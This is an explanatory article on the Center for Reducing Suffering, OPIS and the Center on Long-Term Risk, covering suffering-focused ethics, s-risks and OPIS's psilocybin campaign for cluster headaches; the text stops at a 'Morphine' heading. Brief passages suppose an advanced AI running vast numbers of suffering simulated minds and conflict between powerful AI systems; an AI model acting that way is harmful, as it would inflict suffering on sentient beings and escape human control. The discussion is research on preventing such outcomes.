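# The Center for Reducing Suffering and Other Organizations Devoted to Preventing Intense Suffering

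## The organizations and the values they start from

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) are small nonprofits that mainly aim to prevent severe suffering in humans and animals. CRS is a research group that thinks mostly about the far future. OPIS is an advocacy group that works mostly on current causes of suffering, such as untreated pain and factory farming. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning.

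### Founders, staff and money

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to its entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Vinding has a degree in mathematics and wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), the fullest statement of the group's moral outlook. Baumann, a former quantitative trader, wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), an introduction to the risk of astronomical future suffering. CRS's *Team* page lists three more people, who handle fundraising, writing and operations, along with a communications consultant, a part-time writer and two advisers. The donation platform Every.org lists CRS as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt American charity, with an address in Colville, Washington. CRS also takes large gifts through a British bank account, according to its *Transparency* page.

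The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has a small budget. In a funding appeal from late 2025, CRS put its past yearly budget at around $125,000 and expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026, with $75,000 in reserve (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). The appeal named seven people, and a reader pointed out that some organizations would spend that much on one salary. A co-founder replied that many of the seven worked part-time, making about 5 full-time equivalents, that pay was moderate, and that the co-founder needed no regular salary. By late 2026, CRS was giving its size as about 3 full-time equivalents. The drop may be smaller than it looks, since CRS had already estimated in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that $200,000 would pay for the equivalent of three full-time people. Individual donors supply all of the money, and nearly all of it goes on staff. CRS spent £89,939 between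 January and October 2024, including £89,040 on salaries and paid work tests, according to its *2024 Financial Report* (2024).

Jonathan Leighton, who trained as a molecular biologist before turning to ethics and advocacy, founded OPIS in 2016. His Manifund profile lists him as its executive director. OPIS is a Swiss non-profit association based in Geneva, with tax-exempt status as a public-benefit organisation, and is funded by private donations. It campaigns for societies to make preventing intense suffering their highest ethical priority, and for particular remedies, such as morphine for dying cancer patients. Its public description includes no budget or headcount, so outsiders cannot compare its size with that of CRS.

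A third organization, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), often comes up alongside these two. It is a London charity that began in July 2013, run entirely by volunteers, and later operated as a project of a Swiss foundation, according to its *Transparency* page. It studies how advanced AI could lead to the worst outcomes, above all through conflict between powerful AI systems, and how to prevent them. In 2024 it had an income of £2.31 million, spending of £2.36 million and 17 employees, according to the *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry at the Charity Commission for England and Wales. Its rate of spending was roughly twenty times that of CRS that year. CLR has since shrunk, and its *Team* page now lists nine staff, plus affiliates. The two groups also share people, with Baumann on CLR's board and the essayist Brian Tomasik advising both.

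### What CRS values

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) thinks that anyone who wants to do good should first get clear about their goals, so its strategic plan opens with three values. It calls the first a "suffering focus," meaning that its primary goal is to reduce suffering, with particular attention to those who are worst off.

The second is antispeciesism, the view that suffering matters equally no matter who experiences it. CRS therefore extends its concern to every sentient being, meaning any being that can have good or bad experiences. CRS includes wild animals, and possibly invertebrates and artificial beings. Philosophers call the set of beings whose interests people take seriously the "moral circle," and efforts to bring in others "moral circle expansion." CRS thinks the present circle is much too small because people routinely ignore beings without political power or representation,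 most obviously farmed animals.

The third value, a long-term focus, combines a moral claim with an empirical one. The moral claim is that suffering matters equally whenever it happens. The empirical claim is that the long-term future contains the vast majority of sentient beings "in expectation", meaning that each possible future is weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a future with a thousand trillion beings counts as a hundred trillion beings. Together, these claims imply that most of the suffering anyone could prevent would occur in the long-term future. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a top priority, rests on much the same reasoning, although most longtermists have worked on human extinction or AI safety rather than on suffering.

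Even if most suffering lies in the future, people alive today may not be able to do much about it, and CRS concedes in its strategic plan that long-term influence is difficult because the future is so uncertain and feedback so poor. CRS nevertheless concludes that its top priority should be to reduce s-risks, which it defines as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) defined the term a little differently in its plans for 2023, describing scenarios in which "a significant fraction" of future sentient beings are locked into misery. The difference could matter for a civilization spread across the galaxy in which one being in a million lives in agony. That could easily be more suffering than Earth has ever seen, and so an s-risk by CRS's definition, but one in a million is hardly the "significant fraction"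 in CLR's.

OPIS shares the first two values almost exactly. It also holds that equal degrees of suffering matter equally, regardless of species. But its statement of principles has no counterpart to the third value, and I suspect this omission explains most of the difference between a group that campaigns for pain relief and a group that studies the far future.

### How much extra weight suffering gets

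Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering but differ in other ways. Knutsson and Vinding describe some that judge actions purely by their consequences, some that centre on virtues such as compassion, and some that balance a principle about suffering against considerations such as respect for autonomy. They also include some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics in the family. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most of these views are pluralistic, meaning that they treat other things as morally important too.

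For views that rank whole outcomes, a toy formula makes the differences in strength easier to see. Let H be all the happiness in a world and S all the suffering, in units of equal intensity, and let the value of the world be

H − w × S

where w is the extra weight on suffering. (Nobody knows how to measure such units. The formula only shows how the views relate.) A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, sets w at 1. Someone with a mildly suffering-focused view might set it at 2, or at 10. Take a world with 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. At w = 1 its value is 950, at w = 10 it is 500, and at w = 20 it is zero. Above 20 the world is worse than nothing.

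The strongest views don't fit the formula with any finite w. Negative utilitarianism holds that we should minimise total suffering and that happiness cannot make up for it, so H drops out. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines a less sweeping position, which he calls LTNU, in "The weight of suffering" (2022), a paper to which the Center for Reducing Suffering published a response. LTNU holds that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond some depth, while happiness may still outweigh anything milder. Under LTNU, for example, a good holiday can make up for a toothache, but no number of good holidays, for anyone, can make up for the worst torture.

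### The empty world

A world with nobody in it has no happiness or suffering, so its value is zero on all of these views. This creates the main philosophical problem for the stronger views. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has accused people who focus only on bad things of "valorizing" the void. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, Chappell holds that utopia is clearly better than an empty void, and that any moral theory worth considering has to recognise this.

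This is not a problem for a view with a finite w, because a utopia has a great deal of happiness and next to no suffering. A defender of LTNU can also rank utopia above the void, provided that nobody there suffers past the threshold, but can't rank the actual world above it, because the actual world contains torture. The problem is most serious for a negative utilitarian, who must say that a utopia with no suffering is only as good as the void and that a utopia with one headache is worse.

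The world-destruction argument is about what this ranking would require someone to do. R. N. Smart gave the classic version in 1958. Suppose a ruler has a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future human suffering, and the lost happiness would not count, so a negative utilitarian ruler would apparently have a duty to use it. Most people take that as a reason to reject negative utilitarianism.

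CRS's writers give several replies, which serve quite different purposes. One is that suffering-focused ethics is a family of views, not a single theory. This answers the objection for many of these views, but not for negative utilitarianism. A person who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness can prefer utopia to an empty world, and a pluralist can add that killing people violates their rights, regardless of the balance of happiness and suffering.

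Teo Ajantaival (2021) argues in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* that even someone who cares only about suffering should see other things as highly valuable, and often necessary, for reducing it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page calls for cooperation with people who have other priorities, warns that efforts to reduce suffering might do more harm than they prevent, and names escalating conflict as one plausible route to very bad futures. Anyone who accepted all this would have strong reasons never to attempt anything like Smart's scenario. That seems right as practical reassurance, but it doesn't answer Smart or Chappell, because Smart stipulates that the weapon works perfectly and Chappell asks which world is better, leaving side effects aside.

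Another reply is that rival theories face similar problems. Johan Gustafsson's draft paper "Against Negative Utilitarianism" acknowledges that many common objections to that theory have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) starts its response to him with that concession. Simon Knutsson, CRS's part-time writer, developed the point in "The World Destruction Argument" (2021). If a classical utilitarian could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with somewhat happier beings, the theory would seem to require it. The world destruction argument therefore gives no one a good reason to abandon negative utilitarianism for classical utilitarianism. This reply doesn't make Smart's conclusion acceptable, though, and a reader who believes in rights may reject both theories. It also fails against Chappell's objection, because a classical utilitarian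 can easily rank utopia above the void.

The negative utilitarian's remaining option is to accept the ranking and deny that it is a defect, on the grounds that nobody in an empty world misses the happiness of utopia, so nobody is worse off. This argument draws on what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that adding bad lives makes the world worse but adding good lives does not make it better. Chappell has argued against the Asymmetry, with a premise about "awesome lives", and CRS has published a response to that too. Here the two sides disagree about the Asymmetry itself, and it is hard to see what either could say to someone who doesn't already share its intuition.

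### What ordinary people think

In a series of studies on these intuitions, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge the value of populations with different numbers of happy and unhappy individuals. According to Vinding's report for the Center for Reducing Suffering, people generally gave misery somewhat more weight than happiness, even when the researchers described the two as equally intense. In terms of the formula, the average person's w is a little above 1. Vinding infers that popular views, on average, imply giving priority to preventing futures with many miserable beings.

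The finding does not support negative utilitarianism. If misery weighs only *somewhat* more than happiness, then happiness still has weight, and enough of it makes a world better than an empty one. These respondents are closer to Chappell than to negative utilitarians on whether an empty world would be better.

A small asymmetry also gives Vinding little support by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight w is 1.5, and that a donor can either cut the chance of a future with a trillion miserable beings by one percentage point or raise the chance of a future with a trillion equally happy ones by the same amount. The first option is then 1.5 times as valuable as the second. But if the same money could raise the chance of the happy future by two points, the second option would be better. A weight that small decides only close cases, and the rest depend on how likely the bad futures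 are and how much anyone can do about them.

A stronger part of Vinding's argument concerns what he calls "asymmetric scope sensitivity". Scope sensitivity is how much a judgment changes with the numbers involved. If people think that a future gets steadily worse as the number of miserable beings grows, but that each extra happy being adds less and less benefit, then the effective w rises with population size and could be very large at astronomical scale. That would support giving real priority to preventing the worst futures. But the argument extrapolates from survey answers to numbers that no respondent can picture, and a person whose enthusiasm weakens after the first billion happy lives may simply be unable to imagine the difference.

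CRS has set out and tried to rebut an objection that also casts doubt on the survey. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success more than a single mating increases it, so evolution plausibly made suffering feel stronger than pleasure. The best possible happiness might still be as intense as the worst possible suffering, even though nobody has felt anything like it. If so, respondents who read "equally intense" may still have pictured the misery more vividly, and the extra weight they gave it would reflect the limits of their experience. This wouldn't prove that the correct w is 1, but it weakens the survey as evidence for a higher value.

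Vinding's practical conclusion requires weaker assumptions than this. Even at w = 1, a trillion miserable lives are an enormous loss, so a classical utilitarian who thought such a future likely and preventable enough would also want to help prevent it.

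## How the Center for Reducing Suffering argues for its priorities

To justify putting s-risks first, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has to show that they are likely enough, and preventable enough, to deserve attention that could go to suffering happening now. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suffering counts equally, whoever experiences it and whenever it happens (a moral claim).
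2. Most sentient beings will probably live in the future (empirical).
3. A few very bad futures may hold most of the expected suffering (empirical).
4. Few people work on preventing those futures (empirical).
5. So reducing s-risks should come first.

The conclusion also assumes that work on very bad futures can succeed, which is an empirical claim, and that preventing suffering should come before other long-term goals, such as making a happy future more likely. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, treats the second assumption as partly moral and partly empirical, since it also depends on how bleak the future looks. The Center for Reducing Suffering is also unsure whether a few very bad futures hold most of the suffering, and lists this as an open research question.

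### Ordinary bad futures and worst cases

Baumann compares three possible futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with an astronomical amount. He thinks the difference between the last two is far larger than the difference between the first two. Preventing the worst future could therefore do more good than eliminating severe suffering from a future that would have about as much as today, even if the worst future is much less likely.

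As an invented example, suppose an ordinary bad future has a 50% chance of happening and would contain 100 units of suffering, while a worst case has a 1% chance and would contain 100,000. The expected suffering is then 50 units from the ordinary future and 1,000 from the worst case. If a donor can reduce either probability by 1% of its current value, cutting 50% to 49.5% averts 0.5 expected units, while cutting 1% to 0.99% averts 10. Working on the worst case therefore averts 20 times as much expected suffering, even though the worst case almost certainly won't happen.

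But the ranking reverses if the donor's money is less than one-twentieth as effective against the worst case. That could easily happen, because factory farms already exist and campaigners can try a reform and see whether it works. Nobody can do that with a catastrophe that may be centuries away. Baumann concedes that s-risks may be much harder to reduce than suffering on smaller scales.

The example also assumes an answer to CRS's open question, because it puts about 95% of the expected suffering in a future with a 1% chance of happening. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann (2021) asked how realistic such a concentration is and suggested treating future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Multiplying many such factors produces a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes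 are fairly mild and a few are extreme. The parameter σ (sigma) sets how extreme they get. By the standard formula, the worst 1% of futures would hold about 9% of expected suffering if σ were 1, 37% if it were 2, and 75% if it were 3. They would hold more than half if σ were above about 2.3. At that value, a future worse than 84% of the others would contain ten times as much suffering as the median future, and nobody knows whether the real spread is that wide.

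Comparisons with familiar harms give mixed support for focusing on worst cases. The worst few wars cause a large share of all war deaths, which favors this focus. But police forces don't devote all their resources to murder, and Baumann doubts that factory farming clearly causes far more suffering than any other present source, given the scale of industrial fishing. He recommends devoting a significant part of resources to worst cases and the rest to other futures.

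The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* argues that even a heavy concentration of suffering would not justify betting on one or two scenarios. It uses word frequencies as an analogy. In a standard collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of the text. Similarly, a tiny fraction of the possible sources could produce half of all future suffering and still number more than a hundred.

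Baumann endorses moderate versions of the premises and describes further work on s-risks as valuable but "not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work." This is more cautious than CRS's statement that s-risks are its top priority, but the two are compatible, because a small group can reasonably specialize in a problem that wouldn't deserve everyone's money, especially if hardly anyone else works on it. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks.

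That number may overstate how neglected the problem is, because future people may also work on it. If a danger threatens everyone, powerful people will have their own reasons to prevent it. Baumann expects less help with dangers that mainly threaten animals or artificial minds, since only a minority may care about these beings.

### How s-risks could come about

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by their causes. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal. Factory farming works this way on a smaller scale, because farmers want cheap meat and the cheapest methods happen to make animals miserable. In a future version, an advanced AI system might run vast numbers of simulated minds to predict how people will behave, and those minds might suffer. (Whether simulated minds could suffer at all is controversial.)

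Agential s-risks come from agents that intend harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. They can also result from threats. In a war between two spacefaring powers, for example, one side might threaten to torture billions of beings unless the other surrenders, and then carry out the threat.

Natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent. Wild animals already suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same suffering on a great many planets would be a natural s-risk. If humans took wildlife to those planets, Baumann would call the result an incidental s-risk. He worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

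He offers all these scenarios as illustrations and thinks they may cover only a small part of the danger. A medieval scholar asked to list future weapons would not have thought of the atomic bomb.

### Are s-risks too unlikely to matter?

Critics may suspect that this reasoning is a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks Pascal for $100 and promises him an infinite sum tomorrow. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but any chance above zero that he is honest, multiplied by an infinite payoff, seems to make it rational to pay. Most people conclude that this argument for paying is flawed, and the case for s-risks could have the same flaw, with astronomical suffering in place of infinite money.

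The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that the probability isn't tiny. S-risks could arise in many separate ways, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of any particular one. If there were ten independent pathways, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the total would be about 1%. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering, and new technology and larger populations could increase the scale. According to Mat Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no less than 1 in 1,000 in *Avoiding the Worst*. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against much smaller risks, including some with odds of one in a million.

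This is a good reply if the estimate is roughly right, but the estimate is a judgment, and CRS admits that nobody can calculate the true figure. The reply also addresses the probability that an s-risk will occur, while a donor needs to know the probability that a donation will prevent one. Suppose the overall risk is 1 in 1,000, and a year of work by a small group reduces it by a millionth of its size. The group's chance of preventing an s-risk is then one in a billion. CRS would need a separate argument for acting on such odds, though doing so isn't necessarily absurd, since voters in large elections also have a tiny chance of deciding the result.

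Critics also can't settle the matter by ignoring every probability below some cutoff. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry notes that a 1-in-100 risk per century is also a 1-in-5.2-billion risk per minute, so whether a risk falls below the cutoff depends on how someone describes it. Rozas complains that Baumann's book overlooks the underlying problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. If an outcome is bad enough, expected-value reasoning lets even a minuscule chance of it outweigh everything else. Rozas acknowledges that nobody has a good alternative yet.

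In its 2022 profile *S-risks*, 80,000 Hours guesses that the likelihood of outcomes worse than extinction is "much lower" than that of extinction, which is part of why it focuses more on extinction. It has kept that estimate, but the profile is now labeled "Sometimes recommended," whereas in 2022 the organization rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area," according to the EA Forum's *S-risk* entry. Anthony DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), agrees in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

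How much this matters depends partly on values. Someone who expects a wonderful future would see human extinction as a great loss, so preventing it, as the likelier danger, may deserve more of that person's effort. A negative utilitarian doesn't count the missing happiness as a loss and has much less reason to shift effort toward preventing extinction.

The probability of s-risks also depends on how they are defined. 80,000 Hours's low estimate is for outcomes worse than extinction. CRS uses a broader definition, and 80,000 Hours thinks a large future population could well experience suffering on the scale it requires. But a classical utilitarian might welcome some of the futures that meet this definition, such as a mostly happy galaxy in which agony is rare. CRS therefore can't combine the higher probability of broadly defined s-risks with the near-universal horror at futures worse than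 extinction.

### Can anyone predictably reduce them?

Knowing that a catastrophe is likely doesn't help people decide what to do if they can't tell which actions would make it less likely. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. A campaign that succeeds today might have the opposite of its intended effect in a thousand years, and the campaigners would never find out.

Baumann raised a related worry in an interview with the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies extend moral concern. Animal advocacy has more at stake in the United States than in Switzerland, but an American advocate also competes with many more people for influence, so the two effects may cancel out. Similarly, a future with trillions of inhabitants has enormous stakes, but those inhabitants will have most of the influence over it.

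The main answer to both worries is lock-in. DiGiovanni describes "persistent states," conditions that last for a very long time once the world enters them, such as a stable global dictatorship. If the world could soon enter either of two such states, and one was much more prone to s-risks, people would only have to predict what makes the better one more likely over the next few decades, not what will happen over the next million years. Later generations also couldn't easily undo their work.

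Baumann is agnostic about how likely lock-in is. He told the Sentience Institute that he was about 80% convinced of longtermism and that most of his doubt was empirical. He also suggests less ambitious strategies, such as improving civilization over the next century or two, or investing money for successors who will know more. These strategies make cluelessness less severe but don't remove it. DiGiovanni grants that it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are dangerous. An investment fund helps only if its future managers still share the donors' aims.

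Another approach is to look for conditions that make many kinds of s-risk more likely, much as smoking contributes to several diseases. Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019) describes four:

- Advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space, which raises the amount of suffering that is possible.
- A lack of effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, competitive pressure or indifference.
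- Weak security and law enforcement against those who want to cause harm.
- Polarized values, which make compromise harder and conflict more likely.

He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, if political factions still compromise, even a small minority that cares about suffering might win cheap protections, such as better stunning of animals before slaughter. But some safeguards could make things worse. Strong military defenses that protect a territory from invasion also protect a ruler who tortures the beings inside it.

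Reducing these risk factors would be worthwhile in many possible futures, so this approach needs fewer predictions than preparing for a particular disaster. It still needs a way to measure progress. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* recommends tracking "proxies," more tangible goals, such as greater cooperation, that stand in for the real one. But it finds no clear consensus on which proxies are best.

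### Malevolent leaders

Baumann studied the danger from malevolent people in more detail with David Althaus of CLR. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people who are extremely high in at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (ruthless manipulation), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Such people often crave power, and some of these traits may help them get it. In one of the paper's worst scenarios, a dictator uses advanced AI to take control of the Earth and becomes immortal by uploading their mind to a computer. Nobody could then restrain the dictator's sadism, and the regime might never end.

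Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that malevolent people can't easily fool. Current questionnaires and interviews depend on honest answers, and the most dangerous people often have enough self-control to avoid prison and a diagnosis. Brain scans that detect pleasure at another person's pain might work better. Institutions could then screen candidates for very powerful positions, much as governments vet people for top-secret clearance. They also favor political measures, including protecting democracy and rewarding cooperation between parties.

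Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might use screening to falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths, and that any imperfect test would misjudge some people. Even a fairly accurate test could misjudge many. For example, if 100 of 10,000 candidates were malevolent and a test were right 95% of the time, it would correctly flag 95 malevolent candidates and wrongly flag 495 others, so about five in six people flagged would not be malevolent.

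The historical case is also weaker than the famous examples suggest. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader long-term risks "fairly weak." Keeping sadists out of absolute power would still be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today, so the case for it doesn't depend entirely on the far future.

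### Widening the moral circle

Kind leaders could still allow an s-risk if they didn't care about the beings who suffered, which is why CRS is interested in moral circle expansion. *Avoiding the Worst* also discusses political reforms, such as moving from presidential to parliamentary government, but gives moral advocacy more attention, according to Rozas.

Baumann's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (2020) argues that the values of powerful people are probably the most fundamental influence on the future, because values determine how people use technology. A society that cared about artificial minds, for instance, might check whether its simulations could suffer before running a trillion of them. Concern for more kinds of beings could help in many futures, so its supporters don't have to rely on one scenario.

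Baumann doubts that future people will come to care about all sentient beings without advocacy, just by reflecting on their values, because economic pressure or self-interest may shape the future instead. A little concern might also be enough if technology made humane options cheap and political factions compromised. Baumann answers that someone would still have to secure that small amount of concern. That's true, but if he is right about compromise, further advocacy might achieve much less after that.

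Advocates also have to decide which beings to speak for. In *Longtermism and Animals* (2022), Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that longtermists have wrongly neglected future animals, given how many there may be and how likely they are to suffer. But farmed animals may not be the most numerous victims, and cultivated meat could make today's farms obsolete. Baumann therefore recommends promoting antispeciesism over veganism, so that the movement eventually includes wild animals, invertebrates and perhaps artificial minds. Nobody knows whether concern for animals will carry over to machines. Baumann told the Sentience Institute that people might care about humanlike robots but ignore an algorithm on a chip.

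Baumann also thinks that, in the long term, whether concern for animals endures matters more than whether a welfare reform passes in 2025 or 2030. The urgency of the work again depends on lock-in. Someone who expects society's values to become fixed within decades should try to improve them now, while someone who doesn't can wait and learn more but has less reason to think that today's gains will survive.

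Critics can also object that advocacy is close to a zero-sum game, with everyone promoting their own values and little changing overall. Baumann sees some merit in this, and says that CRS tries to encourage moral reflection and develop its views as well as spread them. That makes CRS more open to correction, but people who reflect carefully might reject its conclusions.

Advocacy could even make things worse. An aggressive campaign might provoke a lasting backlash or deepen polarization, which is one of Baumann's risk factors. He also notes in *Risk factors for s-risks* that more compassion might increase agential s-risks. One possible reason is that threatening to torture animals or artificial minds only works on someone who cares about them. Rozas considers such backfires much less plausible than the benefits. That seems right for suffering caused by indifference, but where the danger comes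 from threats, wider concern could give an aggressor more victims to threaten unless people also find better ways to prevent conflict.

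## How the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering works

OPIS focuses first on people and animals who are in agony now, and most of its campaigns have been about severe pain that existing drugs might relieve. More recently it has also tried to change how governments make decisions, partly because its founder, Jonathan Leighton, fears that an uncompassionate political system could become permanent.

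### Why extreme suffering comes first

Leighton sets out his ethics in *The Tango of Ethics* (2023) and, more briefly, in the journal paper *Pragmatically reframing ethics*. He avoids calling actions right or wrong and instead asks which situations urgently need to change. He defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that someone undergoes involuntarily and wants to escape, so there is always some urgency to relieve it. He sees no such urgency to create happiness. In a Sentientism podcast interview, *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, he gives the example of a barren planet. People may want to fill it with life, but it doesn't need to be filled.

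Leighton concludes that no amount of bliss can justify extreme suffering, by which he means suffering so bad that the person would, at that moment, rather die. He also denies that enough mild pains can add up to agony. A person can climb many small hills without getting the altitude sickness that a single Himalayan trek can cause. Similarly, a million people's mild headaches don't put anyone in agony.

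This is true of what people feel, but it doesn't settle what matters more. Someone could accept it and still prefer to cure the million headaches. The argument from urgency has a similar gap, because what can't wait may not be what is most valuable. That argument will mainly persuade people who already accept the Asymmetry between good and bad lives.

Leighton calls his framework "xNU+". According to OPIS, "NU" stands for negative utilitarianism, "x" for the priority of extreme suffering, and "+" for people's need to lead happy, meaningful lives. In *New book The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton describes xNU+ as a form of negative utilitarianism. It is an unusual form because negative utilitarians normally want to minimise total suffering, while Leighton thinks that very different intensities of suffering can't sensibly be added together.

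Leighton uses the plus sign to accommodate the wish that life continue. He thinks a detached observer would see no urgency in prolonging existence for its own sake, and that much of our attachment to existence comes from "existence bias", a term from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. But he also thinks no ethical system could work without respecting this attachment and people's strong intuitions against harming others. He would respect both even if doing so led to more extreme suffering.

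A ruler who followed xNU+ would therefore have no duty to use the painless weapon in R. N. Smart's thought experiment, for the practical reason that people could not live by an ethic that demanded it. Leighton gives no rule for how much extreme suffering to accept for the sake of these intuitions, so two followers of xNU+ could disagree about whether to have a child who will probably be happy but might one day suffer unbearably. This fits his view that many ethical questions have no purely rational answer.

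### From cluster headaches to a change in the law

The cluster headache campaign applies these ideas to one condition. Patients often compare an attack to a red-hot ice pick going through one eye into the brain, and some bang their heads against a wall to distract themselves. Attacks typically last an hour and can come eight to ten times a day. According to OPIS, about 85% of patients have bouts lasting one to three months, once or twice a year, while the rest have chronic attacks that can go on for years. OPIS estimates that about one person in 1,000, or roughly 8 million people now alive, will have the condition at some point.

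Standard treatments help many patients but not all. Sumatriptan injections can stop an attack quickly, but patients can typically use them only twice a day because of the risk to the heart. Oxygen is safer, but it can take 10 to 15 minutes to work and some patients don't respond. Many patients have therefore turned to psychedelics such as psilocybin (the active ingredient in magic mushrooms), LSD and DMT, which are illegal in most countries.

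In November 2020, Leighton (2020), in *Legalising access to psilocybin to end the agony of cluster headaches*, called on governments to remove the legal barriers. Several neurologists and ethicists co-signed the policy paper. It made three recommendations, which Leighton, in *Removing the legal barriers to treating the excruciating pain of cluster headaches*, summarised for a medical ethics blog:

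- Let doctors prescribe psilocybin, LSD and related drugs for cluster headaches, and let suppliers produce or import them.
- Stop prosecuting diagnosed patients who buy or possess small amounts, or who grow their own mushrooms.
- Consider decriminalising or legalising drugs more generally, which would also make it easier for patients to treat themselves.

*Exploratory investigation of a patient-informed low-dose psilocybin pulse regimen* (2022), a double-blind trial, provides the best evidence on psilocybin. Researchers randomly assigned 16 patients to receive either low-dose psilocybin or a placebo in three doses about five days apart, and analysed the results of 14. Over three weeks, weekly attacks fell by 3.2 from an initial 9.6 in the psilocybin group and barely changed from 8.9 in the placebo group. But with so few patients, a difference at least this large would arise about one time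 in four even if the drug did nothing (p = 0.251). The researchers described the efficacy results as negative, partly because the trial was small.

At least six months later, ten patients came back for another round of psilocybin. Their attacks fell from 18.4 a week to 9.8, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.013), according to *Psilocybin pulse regimen reduces cluster headache attack frequency* (2024). However, the researchers compared these patients with their own earlier diaries, not with a placebo group. The patients also began with about twice as many attacks as the average in the first round. If some returned because their headaches had become unusually bad, they might have improved anyway. A Danish trial also had no placebo group. Its ten chronic patients had 31% fewer attacks after taking psilocybin, and one had none for 21 weeks, according to Madsen, Petersen and colleagues in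 *CCH attack frequency reduction after psilocybin correlates with hypothalamic functional connectivity* (2024).

OPIS relies heavily on patients' own reports, which are more favorable. In one study it cites, more than 70% of people who had tried psilocybin or LSD got at least moderate protection, and 40% got complete protection. The review *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation* describes a survey of 643 Dutch patients in which 56–60% of those who had used these drugs reported fewer attacks. Among 85 people who had used DMT to stop attacks, about two-thirds said it completely eliminated the pain, and over half said it worked in under 30 seconds.

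The trials and the reports both suggest a benefit, but they differ in how large and how certain it appears. People helped by a drug may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Most patients' bouts also end on their own, so someone who takes psilocybin near the end of a bout may wrongly credit the drug. Leighton's policy paper called it vanishingly improbable that so many independent reports were due to chance or artefact. Chance is an unlikely explanation for thousands of reports, but they could still share the same bias.

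The trials may also miss some of the benefit. They used fixed low doses, while patients at home can adjust theirs. They tested only whether psilocybin prevents attacks, not whether a psychedelic can stop an attack that has already begun, the use with the most dramatic reports. Two trials of LSD may soon provide better evidence on prevention. Radboud University Medical Center's *LSD to Improve Cluster Headache Impact Trial* compares a placebo with 25 micrograms of LSD every three days for three weeks, and University Hospital Basel's *Lysergic Acid Diethylamide (LSD) as Treatment for Cluster Headache* also includes a placebo.

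Leighton argues that patients this desperate should have access to psilocybin even if doubts about its efficacy remain. That seems reasonable for people whom standard treatments have failed, since the patients in these small trials tolerated it well. General decriminalisation needs other evidence to support it, because it would affect many people who don't have cluster headaches.

### One patient in Canada

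A Canadian case raised the question of how much evidence a government should require before allowing a treatment. Jody Lance, a patient in Alberta, had found that small doses of psilocybin helped him, and in 2023 his neurologist asked Health Canada for permission to treat him with it. The neurologist argued that Lance's response to the drug was better evidence about Lance than any trial on other people. An official refused, citing the unfavorable result of the only randomised trial.

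Canada's Federal Court (2024) ruled that the refusal was unreasonable, because the official had not seriously engaged with the main arguments and had ignored Lance's constitutional claims. It ordered a new decision but did not rule that psilocybin works. Health Canada gave permission two weeks later, on 7 June 2024. According to DoubleBlind, Lance was the first cluster headache patient in Canada to get such access.

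OPIS presents this as the culmination of its partnership with TheraPsil, a Canadian nonprofit. TheraPsil's legal adviser represented Lance and his neurologist, and it is hard to tell how much OPIS contributed. Switzerland also allows some patients to use psychedelics, but OPIS doesn't claim credit for those rules. There is no good evidence that its campaign has changed any country's drug laws. In November 2026, OPIS was still asking for such changes. Its submission to a United Nations expert panel called for medical access to controlled drugs, including at home.

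### Morphine

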